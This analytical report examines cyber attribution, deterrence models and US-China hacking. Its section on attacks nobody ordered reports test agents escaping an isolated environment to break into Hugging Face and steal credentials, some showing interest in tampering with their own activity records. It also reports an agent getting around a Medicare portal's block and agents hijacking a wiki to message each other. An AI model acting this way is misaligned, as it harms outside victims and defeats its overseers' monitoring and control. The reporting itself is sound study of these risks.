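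Reused tools can mislead investigators about which group carried out an attack and which government was behind it. Hackers buy, copy and steal each other's software, so finding a group's code in a network doesn't prove that the group was there. Experts suspected the Chinese government of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American networks in the early 2000s. But according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the culprits could also have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country leaving a false trail.

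Investigators sometimes uncover attempts to blame a cyberattack on someone else. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but security researchers soon recognised that the resemblance was faked. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

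Major states are often good at identifying attackers because they have evidence from outside the victim's network. They can intercept traffic, recruit informants and hack the attackers themselves, as the NSA did with BYZANTINE CANDOR. To mislead them, an attacker would have to lay a false trail consistent with all of this evidence.

A long campaign also gives the attacker many chances to make a mistake. If the victim has an independent 30% chance of identifying the attacker after each operation, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.7^11) of doing so at least once in eleven operations. Deniability is therefore much more useful to a state that wants to disrupt a rival once than to one that wants to do it continually.

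Identifying an attacker can still take a long time. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a month of the 2014 attack on Sony, which was quick. Governments may also wait long after identifying an attacker to announce it, because an announcement can reveal their sources. In a crisis, even a few days may be too long, as the Solar Sunrise scare suggests.

### Deterrence when the evidence is imperfect

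Imperfect evidence is a particular problem when a victim has several possible enemies. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing any number of potential attackers, each of whom decides whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal, representing its evidence, that may miss an attack, indicate one that didn't happen, or identify the wrong attacker. The defender wants to punish only the guilty, and must decide whether to retaliate and against whom.

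A sensible defender also considers who tends to attack. Suppose states A, B and C each launch 100 attacks, and the evidence points to the real attacker 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time. The evidence therefore points to B 100 times, and B is guilty in 60 of those cases. The next two rows show what happens if A, and then B as well, becomes more aggressive.

| Attacks by A, B and C | Times the evidence points to B | B is guilty | Confidence that B is guilty |
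|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 400, 100, 100 | 160 | 60 | 37.5% |
| 400, 400, 100 | 340 | 240 | 71% |

A defender that retaliates only when it is more than 50% confident will punish B in the first case but not in the second. B's behavior and the strength of the evidence against it are the same in both cases, but A's aggression makes the defender less confident that B is responsible.

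Baliga and colleagues find this effect in their general model. An attacker that becomes more aggressive becomes more "suspect", which makes the others less suspect and encourages them to attack more too. The effect has a limit because B attracts suspicion again once it attacks more often, as the last row illustrates.

Automatically blaming the usual suspects can weaken deterrence. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Blaming China by default would also weaken deterrence against China itself, because a state that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has little to gain from restraint. A slide presentation on the model, published by NSI (2019), recommends concentrating retaliation on the adversaries it is most likely to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

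Better attribution can also weaken deterrence. In the first row, the defender retaliates against B whenever the evidence points that way, and so punishes 60 of B's 100 attacks. If a new technique proves B's guilt in 30 of those 60 cases, the other 70 cases in which the evidence points to B include only 30 real attacks by B. The defender's confidence in those cases drops to 43%, and it stops retaliating in them. B is then punished for 30 of its attacks instead of 60, so it has less reason to hold back, though the defender also benefits by no longer punishing B for other states' attacks.

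A defender can reduce this problem by committing to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues conclude that the policy should not promise more retaliation after every signal, since some signals are weak evidence of who is guilty. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) presents a related model in which the defender can advertise its ability to retaliate, and finds that these signals can sometimes deter an attacker even if they are noisy.

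These mathematical results don't show how often governments behave this way, but they help reconcile deniability with retaliation in the claim about low-level conflict, because the evidence can be strong for some operations and weak for others. They also show why other players matter in a contest between the United States and China. Russia, North Korea or a criminal gang could disrupt an American AI company while suspicion fell on China.

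### False alarms when nobody has cheated

States that deal with each other repeatedly face another problem, which economists first studied in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter consider firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that customers bought less.

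In the model, firms respond to a low price by competing fiercely for a fixed period before returning to restraint. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms can work out that nobody has cheated, but they must still carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

Suppose the United States and China tacitly agree not to disrupt each other's AI work, and both keep the agreement. Each month, the United States has a 5% chance of mistaking a bug or a criminal's intrusion for Chinese sabotage. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then

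1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

If China is equally prone to mistakes, and the two countries' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one has a false alarm during the year is about 71%.

Suppose each false alarm sets off three months of mutual sabotage, after which both countries return to restraint. Each calm period would last about ten months on average, so they would spend about 23% of their time sabotaging each other even though neither had broken the agreement. If the punishment were permanent sabotage, as in the earlier repeated game, a single false alarm would end cooperation for good.

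Both countries could insist on stronger evidence before responding. If this cut each country's chance of a false alarm to 1% a month, the chance of at least one between them in a year would fall from 71% to about 21%. But they would also miss more real sabotage, which would make cheating more tempting.

The 5% figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. False alarms could also do more harm between governments than between the firms in the model. American officials responding to a false alarm would probably believe that China had attacked, while Chinese officials would see an unprovoked American attack. Neither side would recognise the episode as a necessary part of keeping an agreement, so they might not return to restraint on schedule.

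### Attacks that nobody ordered

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. In mid-2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems at least twice without anyone telling them to.

The better-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but from 8 July they found ways onto the public internet. They then looked for solutions to their test problems at Hugging Face and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

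Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous system carried out from start to finish. Investigators analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model, or tell whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. The company reported the case to law enforcement.

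OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

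Attribution took nine days after the break-in began, even though the two companies were cooperating. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious scanning inside its network to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents were attacking anyone, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly said no.

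Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, confirmed much of the account, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that their review found at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own activity. Such tampering could make attribution harder in future, because those records are the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do.

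The other case came to light much more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

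Australia's government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI says it found out in August, during a wider review of its agents' behaviour, and it notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. It sent the notice to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, and the national cyber security centre heard about it five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government also checked OpenAI's activity on three other official websites, which Marles said appeared entirely normal.

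No one appears to have wanted the break-in in either case. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), uses the term "specification gaming" for cases where an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. For example, an agent asked a question about health spending may treat a locked page as an obstacle to get past.

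Investigators used to be able to assume that whoever ran the machines used in an attack had usually intended it, or was working for someone who had. With an AI agent that can act without orders, they may correctly trace the attack to a company's computers and identify the company's model, and still be wrong to conclude that anyone there meant to attack.

Some agents have been easier for outsiders to trace. In May and June 2026, agents took over a German programmers' wiki and used it to exchange messages. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that they called themselves names such as "OAI researcher No. 26". Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that the company had shut the agents down. That is reasonable evidence, but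 a state that wanted to frame an American company could easily fake such names and messages.

### How a rival government might have read these events

No government has published an assessment of how it would have responded if OpenAI's agents had broken into its country's AI laboratories, so any answer is an inference. If the agents had looked for their solutions at a Chinese AI company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have found stolen credentials, previously unknown software flaws, copied source code and a trail leading towards the most prominent AI company in the United States. They would probably have suspected American intelligence, at least at first.

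A careful analyst might have found it odd that the agents went to great trouble to copy material from a hacking benchmark, a set of test problems that a spy agency would hardly need to steal. But the agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network and gained administrator-level control of some of its systems, which would look much like pre-positioning. An official who already feared an American bid for dominance would probably find the credential theft and administrator access more persuasive than the copying of the benchmark.

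An American explanation alone might not have helped much, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. Detailed records would be better evidence, because a false account would be harder to keep consistent. OpenAI published a long technical report, and both OpenAI and the outside reviewers published Chinese translations. But those documents appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in began, and China might have retaliated by then.

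The Chinese reaction was fairly calm. A newspaper published by China's science ministry, quoted by ChinaTalk, said that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. China's Ministry of State Security treated the wiki episode as a safety failure and warned that such agents are hard to trace. In September the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, named American models as a risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chinese officials therefore seem willing to accept that agents can attack without orders, though this is easier to accept when the victim is someone else and the company responsible has already admitted responsibility.

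Australia is also a poor guide to how a rival would behave. It is an American ally, and Albanese could take his complaint directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. China's leaders would have less reason to trust Altman. Likewise, if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American laboratory and the company said nothing, officials in Washington would probably assume that Beijing had ordered it.

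Agents acting without orders would worsen the outcomes in both of the earlier models. In the first row of the table, the evidence pointed to B 100 times, and B was guilty in 60 of those cases. Suppose runaway agents on computers in B add another 50 attacks that point to B. The defender's confidence that B's government is responsible falls from 60% to 40% (60 out of 150), so the defender stops retaliating and B can attack more safely. If the defender retaliates anyway, it will punish B more often for attacks that B's government never ordered. In the repeated game, the agents would raise the rate of false alarms.

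A victim could hold each government responsible for every agent that attacks from its territory, so that it wouldn't have to determine whether the government intended the attack. That would give governments a strong reason to control their AI companies, but it would also mean retaliating for accidents.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which American officials and analysts had to respond to a cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The exercise ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and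 elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials.

Each session lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, participants learned of a huge attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

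In every session, the participants' advice during the first stage depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

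Participants recognised that the United States could not do all of these at once, because mobilising against China would make it very difficult to ask for China's help. Participants were also more inclined to act aggressively when unsure whether further attacks were coming, so waiting for better evidence would have been hard.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted the government to be able to identify an agent's owner quickly and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face case suggests that this would be difficult even with the owner's help.

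The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. RAND designed it to raise the questions officials would need to answer, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants would have acted against China before learning the truth. An attack that killed 26 people would also go well beyond low-level conflict. A government whose training run had failed for unknown reasons would have more time and could improve its defences while it investigated. But it would face a similar choice between punishing a rival and asking it for help, and if it chose wrongly, it might lose the cooperation it needed to learn what had happened.

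## What the United States and China are known to have done to each other

The United States and China regularly accuse each other of hacking and almost never admit to it, so outsiders depend on what the accuser chooses to publish. American prosecutors often release sworn affidavits with dates, internet addresses and payment records. These are fairly good evidence, but the judge who approves a seizure hears only the government's side, and few cases reach trial because the suspects are in China. Chinese accusations tend to come from Chinese security companies or from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which American prosecutors name as a customer of some of the hackers they pursue.

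The public record contains many more detailed cases against China than against the United States. This doesn't show that China hacks more, because American intelligence agencies rarely comment on their operations and no Chinese court can make them do so. But Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* quotes President Trump as saying in a Fox News interview in late 2026, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

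### Pre-positioning in infrastructure

In May 2023 Microsoft exposed a group of hackers that it called Volt Typhoon and linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the FBI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

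The agencies published the group's methods in detail but had to infer its purpose. Water utilities hold few secrets that a spy would want, and the hackers seemed to be working their way from office computers towards the equipment that runs the machinery. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, but did not report that it had disrupted any.

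In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior official at the US agency CISA, said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government were still positioning themselves inside critical infrastructure to disrupt it later, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*.

China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions, and a Chinese cybersecurity agency claimed in 2024 that the Americans had invented Volt Typhoon. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that a Chinese official had made indirect remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. Most of the American delegation took the remarks as an admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan.

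If the Americans understood correctly, Volt Typhoon was meant to hinder or deter the United States in a conflict over Taiwan. No published evidence ties the campaign to AI, although hackers with access to a power company's network might also be able to cut off electricity to a data centre it supplies.

China made a similar accusation in October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had penetrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Phone networks, power grids and financial markets rely on accurate time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by attacking the phones of the centre's staff, and later used stolen passwords and 42 hacking tools to get into its network. Global Times reports that Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described this as preparation for possible large-scale destructive operations and complained that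 the United States had never responded.

The accusation is plausible, since documents Snowden leaked show that the NSA has hacked Chinese targets. But such an intrusion could serve espionage as well as pre-positioning, and China's account is the main evidence for both the break-in and its purpose. The centre is also general infrastructure rather than an AI project.

### Spying on governments

In autumn 2024 American officials disclosed that a group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several telecommunications companies. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the FBI considered the breaches a broad and significant espionage campaign by the Chinese government. The hackers obtained customers' call records and accessed the private messages of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. They also tried to copy information about court-ordered surveillance,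 which could have helped China learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

China rejected the accusation. In August 2025 the United States and allied countries published a technical advisory that linked the activity to three Chinese companies. Salt Typhoon has no obvious connection with AI, and governments' interest in foreign politicians' conversations predates language models.

The evidence for the latest accusations is thinner. In November 2026 news organisations reported breaches at the Department of Agriculture, at an FBI database that police forces use to share information about suspects, and at a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. Volz, Pager and Barnes report in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* that, according to people familiar with the CIA case, it had not put classified material at risk. On 4 December The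 New York Times reported that Chinese-linked hackers were probably responsible for all three breaches. Dnews, a Greek news site, relays that officials had become more confident of this since the previous week.

The officials were anonymous, and the reports include no evidence that outsiders could check. An early clue was that the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer, but anyone can download it. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) notes that the FBI had already documented several groups using it. Sources had told CNN that the CIA breach did not appear to be related to the FBI one, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). Both accounts could be true if separate Chinese groups were involved, or investigators may have learned more in the following days.

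The Chinese embassy called the accusations politically motivated disinformation. Hindustan Times points out that it is unclear whether the hackers were doing more than the opportunistic probing of earlier years.

The Agriculture Department case shows how easily spying and disruption can look alike in a list of incidents. Defence24 reports that officials responded to the breach by shutting down several applications, which disrupted financial tools used to support payments to farmers. There is no public evidence that the hackers wanted to interfere with the payments.

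### Contractors and constant scanning

In August 2026, the United States seized domains belonging to a group called QTFY, and American prosecutors unsealed an FBI affidavit that describes the group in detail. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), QTFY worked for a contractor called Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company and had two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter.

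QScan searched the internet for vulnerable machines and tried to break into them automatically. QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through hijacked home routers and other devices, so that an attack directed from China appeared to come from somewhere near the victim. Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026) reports that QScan carried code for more than 200 attacks and processed over 2 million tasks on one day in 2024, or about 23 every second. That is close to continuous probing, though the targets were spread around the world.

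Despite these precautions, the hackers left a trail. The Bureau describes how the FBI traced the internet address behind two attempts to break into NASA in August 2019 to an account registered to a man in Changsha, China. Google's records linked that account to others through shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies. Investigators also found that someone had used a Chinese bank card to pay $85.70 for one of the domains the tools relied on.

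The FBI also found payments from the Ministry of State Security to the contractor, and some of the hackers were former soldiers who used their military connections to win work. This is good evidence that the Chinese state was a customer, but weaker evidence that it ordered any particular break-in, because the group also had customers outside the Chinese government, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*.

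The list of victims can also make the hacking look more successful than it was. The Justice Department included NASA and the US Senate, but NASA had already fixed the flaw when the hackers tried to exploit it in 2019. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that the attempts on the Senate in March 2026 also failed.

Other operations succeeded. In May 2024 the group exploited a newly disclosed flaw in Check Point security equipment and stole server settings and account information from more than 300 American organisations. Later that year it used a previously unreported flaw in an Ivanti product to enter three Department of Energy laboratories. The published accounts don't name the laboratories or report that the hackers took anything related to AI, but there may be a connection, because some of the department's laboratories do AI research on very large computers. The Chinese foreign ministry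 said that the American statement lacked evidence.

Six weeks later, the United States acted against another contractor, Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts whose hackers security researchers often call Flax Typhoon. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind two more tools, Microscan and FishHub, which the company operated.

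In 2022, Microscan examined networks including those of a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and gas and power companies in Taiwan, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). The court filings don't establish that the hackers got into any of these networks, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. The hackers did break into two Taiwanese universities after scanning them, and about 20 universities in Taiwan were confirmed victims of FishHub.

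Integrity Tech had rejected earlier American allegations and said it operated legally. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the new allegations by accusing the United States of double standards. The number of Taiwanese targets suggests that the company's clients were interested in Taiwan, an interest Chinese intelligence would be expected to have with or without a race to build AI.

### The disruption that one side admits

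The clearest public cases of disruption between the two countries are American operations against Chinese hacking tools. The FBI disabled QScan and QTRouter by seizing the domains that QTFY used, which were written into both tools' code. Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026) lists three earlier operations. In 2023, the FBI disabled a network of hijacked devices used by Volt Typhoon. It disabled a similar network used by Flax Typhoon in 2024, and in 2025 it removed Chinese spying software from more than 4,000 American computers.

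These operations differ greatly from the covert sabotage of an AI laboratory. The FBI had court approval, announced what it had done, and acted on domains and devices within American jurisdiction. It targeted tools for breaking into other people's networks. Chinese officials looking for evidence of an American campaign against their country's AI companies would learn very little from these seizures.

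The known operations show how an exchange can continue after a successful disruption. In 2024 the FBI took down a network of more than 200,000 devices that Integrity Tech had built, but attackers were still running FishHub in March 2026, and the Justice Department had to go to court again. Under the decision rule, repeated disruption makes sense when the target can recover and the operation still requires few resources. An open seizure also carries less risk of retaliation than secret sabotage in China, which may be why the United States is willing to keep carrying out seizures.

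### Theft from AI developers

The most direct accusation of state spying on AI developers comes from China. An unnamed cybersecurity expert told Global Times that NightEagle, a hacking group the expert traced to the United States, had been attacking leading Chinese companies and institutions since at least 2023. Its targets included organisations working on semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and large language models. In one case the hackers stole emails from important accounts for nearly a year. The expert also claimed that, after China's large-model industry began to grow quickly, NightEagle launched sustained attacks on sectors deploying large-model applications.

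If this account is accurate, it describes the kind of shift towards AI that defenders of the causal claim need to show. But the account appeared in a state newspaper's article answering American accusations. The Chinese security company QiAnXin had described NightEagle in July 2025, and placed the group in North America partly because it worked between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time, which in summer is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Washington. Working hours are a useful clue, but a group based elsewhere could copy them, and they don't distinguish the NSA from any other American organisation. In addition, many companies that deploy large models do not develop frontier AI.

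The clearest theft of American AI secrets that prosecutors have linked to Chinese state interests was committed by an employee rather than an outside hacker. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres. To convict him of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but they did not have to prove that the government sent him.

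Suspected Chinese hackers have also stolen proprietary software from American technology companies and used it to look for new flaws, the security company Mandiant reported in September 2025 (Lyngaas, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach US software and law firms amid trade fight*). They had broken into cloud-computing companies, software developers and law firms. The report does not identify any frontier AI developer among the victims, and the hackers apparently wanted at least some of the software to help them break into other networks.

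AI companies are probably vulnerable to this kind of theft. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI exposed to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. An outside assessment might miss defences that the company keeps secret, or weaknesses that only its staff could find. Either way, these reports don't establish whether anyone has already broken in.

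These cases show that Chinese state-linked hackers steal from American technology companies, and that someone has stolen AI secrets for China's benefit. None is a publicly proven case of either government's hackers breaking into a frontier AI company and taking a model or the methods for building one. Such thefts may well have happened, but this is an inference from how often both countries spy and how valuable the secrets are.

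### Sabotage and the limits of a silent record

None of the cases above involves a state using a cyberattack to sabotage a frontier AI project. The accusations of pre-positioning concern infrastructure, the NightEagle accusation concerns theft, and the American seizures concern hacking tools. The evidence that rivals continually disrupt each other's AI work is therefore much weaker than the evidence for spying.

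Several parties would have reasons to keep sabotage quiet. The attacker would want to avoid retaliation, the sabotaged company would worry about its customers and investors, and its government might want to protect its sources. The FBI started looking into QTFY's attempts on NASA in 2019 but did not unseal its affidavit until 2026. If a state sabotaged an AI company in 2025, the public might not hear about it for years.

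A company can keep such an incident from the public, as OpenAI did for more than a year after an earlier theft. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but outsiders could not check until the newspaper reported the theft.

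The absence of publicly known sabotage is weak evidence against occasional sabotage, but it may be fairly strong evidence against a large and continuous campaign, depending on how likely each act is to become public. If each act had an independent 5% chance of becoming public within a few years, the chance of hearing about none would be about 60% for ten acts (0.95^10) and about 0.6% for 100. If the chance were only 1%, 100 acts would all remain unknown about 37% of the time.

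The true figure is unknown, and the cases wouldn't be independent if one government decided to conceal them all. But American officials are usually eager to publicise Chinese hacking, and an attack that ruined a famous company's training run would give them a powerful accusation. Chinese officials would have a similar incentive if they could prove that the NSA had sabotaged DeepSeek. This makes it harder to believe that both countries constantly sabotage each other's AI projects without anyone saying so.

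### Whether competition over AI explains the hacking

Much of the known activity began before the present race to build large AI models. The US Department of Justice, for example, dates hacking by the Chinese contractor i-Soon to about 2016. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient start date for that race, though China had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

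| Operation | Earliest reported activity | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | About 2016 | Collecting information for Chinese ministries |
| Integrity Tech's Microscan | 2017 | Finding networks that clients could enter |
| QTFY | 2018 | Providing access and stolen data to customers |
| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | Preparing to disrupt infrastructure |
| Alleged NSA operation against the time centre | 2022 | Espionage or pre-positioning |
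| NightEagle | 2023 | Stealing secrets, including about AI |

Only NightEagle first appears after ChatGPT's release, and it may have started earlier, because its date is when Chinese researchers began monitoring it. An AI race that started in 2022 cannot have caused operations that were already under way. It is harder to rule out that the race led the governments to expand those operations or point them at new targets.

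Counting attacks on AI companies would not be enough to show such an expansion. The attacks would have to rise faster than AI's commercial importance before they suggested a special fear of the technology. Suppose AI developers received 2% of Chinese intrusions into American technology companies in 2021 and 6% in 2026. If their share of the technology industry's value had also risen from 2% to 6%, hackers who were simply stealing from valuable companies would produce the same figures.

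Published counts of attacks reflect automation, and what the counter includes as an attack, more than how much a government wants to harm its rival. A Chinese government centre reported that the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin had faced more than 270,000 cyberattacks from abroad, according to Global Times. QScan alone could process more than seven times that many tasks in a day.

A list of victims can also mislead readers about motives when hackers take whatever they can get. QTFY broke into more than 300 organisations within days of learning about a flaw in equipment they all used. Some of those organisations may have interested Chinese intelligence, but others may have been hacked only because they had not yet installed an update. If an AI company had been among them, that would have been weak evidence that the hackers were looking for AI.

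Mandiant thought that the hackers it described in 2025 were collecting intelligence that could help Beijing in its trade dispute with Washington, and law firms would be useful targets for that. But some of the hackers had been inside their victims' networks for more than a year, so they got in before the new tariffs that spring. They may have used access they already had to answer new questions about the dispute. New spying on AI companies could likewise come from redirecting an existing programme, without a new decision to start hacking.

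Other motives explain most of the cases at least as well as competition over AI does. Ordinary political espionage is enough to explain Salt Typhoon and probably the breach of the CIA's analysis system. Military planning is the best explanation for Volt Typhoon, especially if Chinese officials did connect it with Taiwan. The contractors had a commercial reason to break into as many networks as possible, because they could sell the access and the data. NightEagle best fits competition over AI, but stealing from Chinese chip and AI companies would also serve military intelligence or help the United States enforce its chip export restrictions.

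These motives can overlap. An official might want a rival's model because it is valuable, because the army could use it, and because the official fears what the rival will build next. The parts of the American affidavits reported so far contain good evidence about who paid the hackers but little about why.

AI has had a clearer effect on how some hackers work. Hackers used Claude in the 2025 campaign, and officials think Artex made the late-2026 breaches easier. In both cases, AI may have increased the number of intrusions without giving the hackers a new reason to attempt them. If these are the main changes so far, a successful US-China agreement about the race to superintelligence could still leave most of the known hacking in place.

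## Why cyber conflict has mostly stayed below war, and whether that will last

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) found that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with military force. The nearest examples involved armed groups. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) mentions an American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas's hackers in 2019, neither of which escalated the wider conflict.

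Escalation can mean that hackers do more damage, or that governments move from hacking to bombs and missiles. There is much better evidence that states avoid the move to bombs and missiles than that they avoid doing more damage by hacking.

### How rivals have responded to cyberattacks

Perhaps the most comprehensive data on this come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues' list of cyber operations between pairs of rival states. Each entry is a major operation that may include thousands of separate intrusions. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen studied 272 of these operations from 2000 to 2016 and counted how often the victim responded with a cyber operation of its own within a year.

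| Victim's known cyber response | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 67% |
| Low severity, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| Other | 35 | 13% |

The United States responded to 25 of the 35 operations in the last row with counter-operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Responses usually matched the severity of the original attack and rarely exceeded it.

These figures suggest that cyber conflict does not escalate easily, but they also cast doubt on the claim that rivals will continually disrupt each other's AI work. The fourth step in that argument is that the victim retaliates, yet two-thirds of the operations had no known cyber response. Some victims may have retaliated secretly. Others may have responded in ways the figures exclude, such as sanctions and indictments, but answering hacking with an indictment is not an exchange of sabotage.

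The data also include few operations that resemble sabotaging an AI project. Valeriano and Jensen separate espionage from "disruption", which covers brief nuisances such as overloading a website, and "degradation", which damages a network or its functions. Spoiling a training run would count as degradation, which makes up only about 15% of the operations, or roughly 40.

Forty operations without a military response don't rule out a modest risk from each one. If each had an independent 2% chance of provoking military force, there would still be a 45% chance that none did (0.98^40). At the same risk per operation, a state that disrupted its rival once a month for three years would have about an even chance of provoking a military response at least once.

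Attackers also choose operations they expect to get away with. A government that expected an attack on a power station to start a war would probably not carry it out, so the attack would never appear in the data. The low rate of escalation is therefore good evidence about the operations states carried out, but weaker evidence about the ones they avoided.

### What surveys find about retaliation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care more about the weapon or the damage when deciding how to respond to an attack. Slides by Schneider, published by NSI (2018), describe nine scenarios of attacks on an American power plant, which varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effect (such as economic damage or deaths). If only the damage mattered, people would want the same response to a cyberattack and a bombing that killed the same number of people.

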